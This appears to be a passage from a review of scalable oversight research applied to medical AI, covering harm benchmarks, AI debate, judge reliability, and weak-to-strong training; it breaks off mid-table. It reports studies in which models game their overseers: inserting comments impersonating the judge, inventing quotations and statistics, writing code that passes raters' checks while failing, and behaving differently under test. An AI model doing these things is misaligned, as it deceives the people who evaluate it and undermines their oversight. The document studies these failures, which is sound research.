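This average has to lie between 40% and 60%, whatever the chance of a positive scan. The 30% figure is outside that range, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. At least one must be wrong by five percentage points or more, because smaller corrections would leave the overall figure below 35% and the other two above it. The physician can work this out without knowing whether the patient has cancer, but she can't tell which figure to correct.

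Passing the test proves much less, because a system can be consistent and still wrong. A system that answered 10% to all three questions would be consistent even if the patient had an obvious tumour and the scan were informative. A system could also apply an outdated guideline consistently to every patient. A low rate of contradictions is therefore a poor basis for ranking systems by accuracy, and training a system to avoid contradictions might only make its mistakes harder to find.

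Some checks compare two versions of the same case. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave specialists 20 possible changes to each of 100 cases, such as an extra item of medical history. The specialists chose ten that changed how the case looked but shouldn't change the advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases. Specialists still had to confirm that the changes were irrelevant, but that is easier than deciding on the best treatment. Anyone using such a test should also repeat the original question several times, because language models can give different answers to identical prompts.

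### Scoring uncertainty and harm

*Humanity's Next Medical Exam* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) discusses how medicine should prepare to evaluate superhuman AI systems. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, July 2026) compares nine existing benchmarks that cover reasoning, medical images, harm and work in electronic health records. It notes that a system with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions may still do poorly when new information conflicts with its first impression. Any benchmark is also limited because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

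SCT-Bench tests how a system responds to new information, using 750 questions from ten international datasets in a format called the script concordance test. A question might describe a patient with chest pain and a suspected blood clot in the lung, add that she has just taken a long flight, and ask how this changes the likelihood of a clot. A panel of experts answers first, and the system earns credit according to how many of them chose the same answer, so more than one answer can earn credit.

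Suppose six of ten experts answer "more likely", three "much more likely" and one "no change". Under the usual scoring for such tests, the most popular answer earns one point, the second earns 3/6, or half a point, and the third earns 1/6. This is fairer than marking every minority answer wrong, but if the flight does make a clot much more likely, a system that says so gets half the credit of one that gives the panel's most popular answer. SCT-Bench can show that a system handles uncertainty as experts do, but not that it handles uncertainty better than they do.

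NOHARM, Wu and colleagues' set of primary care cases, measures how much harm a system's advice could do. For each case, the researchers collected possible actions from eight language models, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A system makes an error if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher or recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

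The revised study focuses on 20 recent language models and four AI tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The maximum in the earlier version was 22.2%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. A benchmark that tests only for false statements would miss many of these.

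The physicians agreed closely on which actions were appropriate, but they could still share a mistake. As with HealthBench's rubrics, a system would earn no points for recommending a better treatment that nobody had listed. It could also lose points for leaving out the treatment the panel preferred. NOHARM is therefore more useful for finding dangerous advice than for recognising advice better than a specialist's.

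Wu and colleagues also used the cases to compare physicians alone, physicians with AI, and AI alone. In a randomised study, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved their scores, but physicians who used it still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

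If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored either set alone. The physicians had evidently thought of some useful actions that the model missed. However, the scoring may favour longer plans, because omissions were the most common serious error. In practice, a patient might not benefit from every additional test.

The researchers also had AI models review one another's advice. Combinations of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own company's work, probably because different companies' models made different mistakes. But the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and some combinations brought no improvement.

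## Helping a weaker judge through debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a person or a weaker model, who acts as judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to oversee AI systems that know more than their judges. It relies on the idea that judging an argument can be easier than answering the question. For example, a physician who cannot answer a question may still be able to tell which of two opponents has made a false claim about it.

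### How a debate works

The judge asks a question, and two equally capable systems give opposing answers. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, then the judge picks a winner. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives a reward and the loser a matching penalty, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

Suppose a patient's count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot, has fallen sharply after an operation. The judge is a junior doctor who knows little about blood disorders. She asks whether heparin, a blood thinner, caused the fall.

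1. System A answers yes. The count has halved since the patient started heparin, which can trigger an immune reaction that uses up platelets.
2. System B answers no. The reaction usually takes at least five days to appear, and the count had already halved by the second day.
3. System A replies that the reaction can start within a day in someone who has had heparin recently, and that another hospital gave this patient heparin last month.
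4. System B replies that the other hospital gave her a different blood thinner.

The doctor settles a specialist's question by reading last month's drug chart. She finds the other drug there and rules for B. She doesn't have to look up how quickly the reaction develops, because the systems agree about it. But if both had learned the same wrong figure, neither would have challenged it, and she would have had no reason to check.

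Irving and colleagues' main argument is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer usually needs a false claim to support it, and an opponent who finds that claim can show it to the judge. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer with no opponent to point out what it omits. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback. The consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

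### Why an opponent helps

Suppose a chess program claims that White can force checkmate in ten moves. If Black has 30 legal replies each time, a written proof covering all of them would contain about 20 trillion lines of play. Instead, two programs can play from that position, one as White and the other as Black, while a judge who needs to know only the rules watches a single game. A perfect White player will win whatever Black does if the claim is true, and a perfect Black player will escape if it is false.

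Irving and colleagues described this advantage using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can check a written proof for any problem in the class NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is larger than NP.

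Perfect play may require an impossible amount of computing. The program playing White might have to search trillions of positions to find the winning moves, so it could lose even though its claim was true. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate to address this problem. They treat a task as a long computation that occasionally requires human judgment. In a simple version, one system writes out every step, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest system can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with exponentially more.

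Zhang and colleagues point out that these proofs treat the human judgments as correct by definition. The proofs therefore don't cover human errors, such as a physician misreading the drug chart.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

To point out the flawed step in an argument, the honest system has to know which step it is. A dishonest opponent could present 100 steps that all look sound, knowing that the conclusion is false but not where the argument fails. If the honest system can't find the flaw either, it has to guess, with a one in 100 chance of naming the flawed step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them.

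Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover then challenges one probability as too high or too low, and the dispute moves to that claim. This continues until the claim is small enough for the judge to decide.

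Suppose the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore rate the conclusion as doubtful without locating the flaw. A prover that can't locate the flaw has no good way to choose which estimate to challenge.

The same arithmetic can cause problems for an honest prover. If each step really had a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion would be about 90% likely, but the prover would have to convince the judge that 99% was too low, and few judges could tell the difference. The guarantee therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities. It also relies on sound human judgments about the smallest claims.

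Nobody has shown that difficult medical questions usually have stable arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implemented the protocol with language models and reinforcement learning, on long texts with verifiable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Early experiments

Most early experiments hid information from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which the judge answers a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without having read it. The debaters have read the story and can show the judge certified quotations. A judge who guesses is right half the time.

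Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of debate didn't help human judges. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate between skilled people worked better than consultancy, but debate between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, however, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

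Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate without hiding anything from the judge, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Part of its benefit in the hidden-story experiments probably came from the quotations, which gave judges facts they could not otherwise see. A physician is more likely to lack the knowledge to interpret a patient's record than to lack access to it, and those experiments don't test whether debate can make up for missing knowledge.

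### People and AI models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on facts that few people know. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about whether a European fusion experiment set a record for sustained fusion energy or never sustained a reaction. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words.

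The researchers recruited 507 people online across five versions of the experiment. Participants chose a statement, rated their confidence, read the arguments, and then answered again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever achieved controlled fusion.

| Judge | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
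| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people | Debate, then simple vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Group of people | Debate, then confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate made individual people significantly more accurate, and consultancy did not. But the debate group had only 92 people, of whom 38 answered correctly at first and 53 at the end. With so few people, their true final accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing. They also started with more wrong answers than the consultancy group, so debate had more to correct.

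In another version, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

People's confidence helped to identify their more accurate answers. Across the debate and group-discussion data, 61.3% of answers after the debate were right. Of the 27.6% of answers given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. A hospital could use such a threshold to decide which answers to accept, but it would need another way to handle the rest.

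Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave the highest accuracy of any human method, but only slightly higher than a simple vote, with 47 of 72 groups correct against 45. Carro and colleagues calculated both results from judgments they had already collected, not from a separate trial of voting. Discussion did not improve accuracy beyond that of the debate alone. People in discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

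The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, though this could be due to chance, and three other proprietary models barely changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to slightly below the score for guessing.

Even after the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was over 20 percentage points more accurate than individual people, probably because it had seen many of the facts in training. People had more to learn from the arguments. Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give AI judges false beliefs, imitating the mistaken participants. Debate corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges given a false belief fell from 13% to 8%.

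Discussion sometimes made groups of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In groups of identical models, lone judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In mixed groups of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These groups combined several models and gave them different personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

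The questions were simple compared with a treatment decision, and no experts in the ten fields had verified the statements. Carro and colleagues also told each debater which side to defend, whereas a real system might choose its own false claims, including ones that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### What a critic has to add

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model says whether it agrees with the solution and why. Neither has to defend a position it considers false. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct.

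One study compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models. Debate raised macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In one of those three pairs, simpler instructions for the judge reduced the gain to about seven points.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that wasn't enough. The judge also had to test the critic's objections. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B debated and gpt-oss-20B judged, reviewers found evidence of checking behind 82% of the judge's correct verdicts under consultancy, but only 31% under debate. The weaker judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them.

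The post *When does debate help a weak judge* describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of its branches, and to reject impossible requests. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic then said that the total for n points can never be lower than 2n − 1. The judge worked out the limit for itself and tried three points with a total of three, where the minimum is five. The program allowed this impossible request, so the judge rejected the program.

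In the second case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program treated zero as a special case. The program contained no such special case, but the judge accepted it.

When debate worked, it helped mainly by leading judges to reject wrong solutions. Judges accepted wrong solutions seven to ten percentage points less often, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This pattern is useful for training, where wrongly accepted answers do the most harm. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

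A hospital could test for both conditions before relying on an AI critic. It would need a small set of cases with known outcomes to compare the critic's accuracy with the physician's and see whether she checks the critic's objections. However, five pairs of models are too few to establish the rule, and programs are much easier to test than treatment plans.

### Cooperation instead of contest

Debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not they are right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the systems cooperate instead. Two AI consultants who disagree look for the crux, the specific claim or inference that divides them, and either can then adopt the other's answer. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final answer. In the heparin case, System A could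 concede once it learned which drug the patient had received.

Jiang and colleagues compared ways for two consultants to help a weaker judge, using 620 difficult exam questions on which one consultant was initially right and the other wrong. Small models acting as judges averaged 19.6% accuracy on their own, 49.2% with debate, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two consultants, and 62.1% with cooperation.

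A judge who ignored the arguments and picked one of the two initial answers at random would have scored 50%, so debate helped here only by narrowing the options to two. Always choosing the more accurate consultant in each pair would have averaged 64.6%, better than cooperation. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two pairs, cooperation scored 56.5%, lower than the 59.3% for separate arguments.

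The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also contributed very little. When the consultants agreed, it adopted their answer on 605 of 607 questions, including those where they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. Cooperation can produce better answers, but a judge who nearly always accepts the result provides little oversight. The method also assumes that the consultants follow their instructions and reason reliably, and checking this is part of an overseer's job. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could use the conflict between the arguments.

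### Training models to debate

A model in training can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Training models to debate might prevent this, since an opposing debater has a reason to expose such tricks. Early attempts did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using models that debated copies of themselves during training.

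Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the idea at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model on an AI judge's verdicts, to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment.

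In the basic version, the model wrote a solution, and the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also argued against the solution as a critic. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the writer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

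Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This gain is modest. Stable accuracy during training is more valuable, because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop.

The critic found real gaps in solutions, but its criticism did not become reliably honest. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, and by late in training it rarely conceded, even when it was told to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them.

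They also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the writer reply brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge. A second round of argument may therefore matter in training, even though it made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests, where the models were not being trained.

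In another experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether by defending a solution or attacking it. The critic learned slowly. It became accurate when trained only to classify solutions, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the slow progress. An AI system that recognises a mistake in a treatment plan might similarly fail to persuade the physician.

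A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had a less encouraging result. Training made the solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. The two experiments used different models, and Wells and colleagues' model could already solve nearly all the problems it was given. It isn't clear which result is more typical.

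Mathematics may also be an awkward test of debate. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer to recent olympiad problems through nonsensical steps. A critic could be right about a faulty step and still lose, because the judge must decide whether the final answer is correct. Few medical questions have a final answer that is so easy to check, and Kenton and colleagues did not test subjective tasks.

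### Judges with predictable errors

Voudouris and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, warn that systematic errors in judgment could allow dishonest debaters to win. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of small claims but always believes a claim that includes a precise statistic. A debater who discovers this can steer every dispute towards such a claim and win far more than 5% of the time with false answers. Measuring the judge's accuracy on ordinary claims would not reveal this weakness.

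Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk. The votes in Carro and colleagues' human experiment are mildly encouraging, but AI jurors often make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlated within juries of a single model. On LLMBar, a test for AI judges, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models.

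A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a jury is worth:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of jurors and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Seven jurors are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes when the correlation is 0.95, and to about 1.35 when it is 0.7. Mixing models from different families didn't make the errors independent, at least when every juror received the same instructions.

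A larger panel of physicians doesn't protect against a debater who exploits a mistake they all share.

### Questioning a single system

Zhang and colleagues use a protocol with no opponent. A judge questions one system, as in consultancy, but acceptance depends only on checks the system has passed. The system's explanations can help her decide what to examine next, but they don't count as evidence. This limits a danger of consultancy, where the system can steer the judge away from facts that would expose it.

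The claim stays fixed during the review, and one failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person keeps a score that starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, where:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim at or below 5%, she accepts only when the score reaches 20 (1/0.05). If she runs out of time first, she rejects the claim. Zhang and colleagues proved that the 5% limit holds even if the system adapts its answers to her questions.

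Suppose a system claims that none of a patient's seven drugs interact dangerously. The physician can pick one of the 21 possible pairs at random and look it up in a reliable reference table. If only one pair is dangerous, she has a 1 in 21 chance of picking it. If she performs each check correctly 98% of the time, the claim must pass 63 random checks before she can accept it. Because she may make a mistake on any of them, she could accept a correct claim as little as 28% of the time.

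She would do better to look up all 21 pairs once. Random checks are more useful when each has a good chance of exposing an error, as in Freivalds' matrix test, where five passed checks would be enough.

In principle, precisely defined mathematical problems don't require a second system. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a single prover answering random questions can establish any true claim in PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues associated with debate. His method turns the problem into algebra, so an error in one place affects the answers to many possible questions. Nobody knows how to do that for a treatment plan, where one wrong dose may leave every other part looking sound.

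Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on two sets of difficult questions, with a second language model in the role of the person. For some pairs of models, but not others, answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two further tests, the first model deliberately defended wrong answers, and the second rejected most of them. No people took part, so the simulations cannot show how reliably a tired physician would carry out the checks.

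## Training a stronger model on weaker supervision

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, learns from a sample of these ratings to predict how people would rate other answers, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot can raise its score by becoming more accurate or more convincing, and becoming more convincing may be easier if the raters know less than it does.

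### Convincing answers that are wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In one version, the reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and in another on general preferences between chatbot answers. They trained a second small model to write programs, rewarding it when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

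Human raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to check an answer against the story, or ten minutes to examine and run a program.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate before | After | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
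| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of correct answers. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than if they had guessed. The story model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every test the raters thought of. In one example, the program written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, but only the later program passed the rater's own checks.

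In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious faults. The experiment had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on whether they sounded good.

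Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward version with full stories for both models. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the shortened stories back, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result probably also depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning. They did not repeat the human ratings or correct the other two versions. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

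Wen and colleagues' results are still good evidence that a model trained to persuade can fool careful people, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Neither version of the story experiment matches the case of a physician rating a superior system, which may know an answer she can't check. In the original, neither the model nor the reward model had the story, and in the corrected version both did. The 2026 debate-training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closer, because the model they trained without a critic learned to fool a weaker AI judge.

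### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels might simply become as inaccurate as the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They used tasks with known answers, so they could measure what the strong model had learned. The procedure has three steps:

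1. Train a small model on true labels, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also use:

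PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose a weak supervisor reads 80% of X-rays correctly, a strong model trained on its labels reads 86% correctly, and the same model trained on true labels reads 92% correctly. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (86 − 80) / (92 − 80), or 50%. A model that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

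| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest models | Rewarding the strong model's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the gap was small | Training through models of intermediate size |
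| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training without labels, although most of the gap remained |

Strong models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by the least on the third task, which most resembles RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques.

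The confidence method produced the largest improvement on language questions. It adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the large model's own prediction, even when it contradicts the label. For the widest gap between supervisor and student, the method raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helped little or did harm on some datasets and when the gap was small.

### Why it can work, and when it fails

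A large model may learn to recognise fractures, or something close to it, before it sees any of the supervisor's labels. The labels then only have to identify what the supervisor wants among the things the model already recognises. Scattered mistakes in the labels do little harm because they tend to cancel out.

Consistent mistakes do more harm than scattered ones, because the strong model can learn to predict the supervisor's opinion instead of using its own knowledge. Suppose a physician labels 1,000 X-rays, making 120 scattered mistakes and missing all 80 subtle fractures of one kind, so she is right 80% of the time. A model trained on her labels that avoids the scattered mistakes but copies the 80 misses is right 92% of the time. If it would have reached 95% with correct labels, it has recovered 80% of the gap between her accuracy and that ceiling, yet it misses every fracture of that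 kind.

Burns and colleagues found signs of both processes. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they were trained to imitate their supervisors. But when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR on the language tasks and five on the chatbot task. The researchers could find that moment only by checking against true answers, which a hospital training a superior system might not have.

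Theory points to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's errors and concludes that the supervisor must perform well on new cases and be well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The strong model must also not train for too long on the weak labels. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model can outperform its supervisor by at least the amount by which they disagree. Anyone relying on that result would need to check the assumptions, because a strong model that disagrees with its supervisor may also be wrong.

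The effect of a wider gap between supervisor and student varies by task. In the original language experiments, larger students recovered more of the gap, while in chess they recovered less. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that on an image-recognition benchmark, the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the supervisor got worse relative to the student's ceiling.

### Why a human supervisor may be different

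The experiments use small models as stand-ins for people, but Burns and colleagues argue that supervision by people could be harder. Large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting human mistakes. They have had much less reason to learn the mistakes of a small language model. Copying the supervisor's mistakes could therefore be a bigger problem when the supervisor is a person, such as a physician.

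The other reason is that the strong model's training data before the experiment included people's correct answers to many similar questions, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had already written down. A system that reads X-rays better than any radiologist has no human examples of readings that good to learn from. Its extra knowledge may be harder to bring out, and its developers would have no true labels for calculating a ceiling or a PGR.

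The strong model may also behave differently on cases its supervisor can't judge. Jin and colleagues, whose work on weak critics is discussed below, cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which strong models met the supervisor's standards on questions the supervisor understood but remained misaligned on others. A physician who tested the system only on films she could read confidently would not discover the misalignment.

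### Adding debate to the labels

One remedy is to improve the weak labels before the strong model learns from them. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), two copies of the strong model argue about each answer for three turns, and weak models train on the arguments and the true labels. Four of these weak models then label new examples, and the strong model learns from their average prediction. The weak models came from Qwen-7B and the strong ones from Qwen-14B, so the gap in ability was small.

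| Task | Weak supervisor | Ordinary training | With debate | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51.3% | 69.2% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| AnthropicHH (preferred replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35.0% | 70.0% |

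Debate beat ordinary training on all four tasks, and also beat consultancy, in which only one model argues. Debate raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, but the gains in PGR look large because the gap was only two to four points wide. On AnthropicHH, the rise in PGR from 35% to 70% means very little, because even the model trained on true labels was right only about half the time.

### Asking for criticism instead of labels

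A physician may not know which dose is right but still notice that a treatment plan ignores the patient's kidney disease. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use weak supervisors in this way in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A weaker model criticises the strong model's answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic only has to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a condition that the answer left out.

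With one attempt per question, criticism raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve only 40% on its own raised the stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

Some of the larger gains come from a more generous measure, which counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. On this measure, the GPQA Diamond score rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. It doesn't test whether someone can pick out the right attempt, as a physician given 16 treatment plans would have to do.

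Part of the improvement probably comes from the model getting a second try. Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had led the model to abandon a correct answer, where they could find any. On IFEval, these bad critiques raised the 16-attempt score from 77.8% to 88.0%, close to the 90.8% achieved with ordinary critiques. The comparison doesn't include a strong model that revises its answer without a critique, so it can't show how much the critic contributed. On GPQA Diamond, the score with bad critiques was 83.3%, slightly below the score without criticism.

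Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give the improved answers without the critic. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful. The model learned to match the word-by-word predictions it had made with the critique when the critique was no longer shown.

Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% halfway through training but fell to 39.3% by the end. The method needs an answer key to decide which critiques to keep, so the experiment doesn't show that weak critics can train a model on questions nobody can answer. A hospital could try the method on past cases with known outcomes, then test whether the benefit extends to new cases.

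### How oversight changes with the gap

Whatever form the supervision takes, it should get harder as the system pulls further ahead. Engels and colleagues estimated how much harder with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The chance that an overseer with rating G beats a system with rating H is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer has a 50% chance. This falls to 24% for an overseer 200 points behind and 9% for one 400 points behind.

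Greater general capability may not help equally in every kind of oversight. The researchers therefore rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent in four games, then fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

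| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
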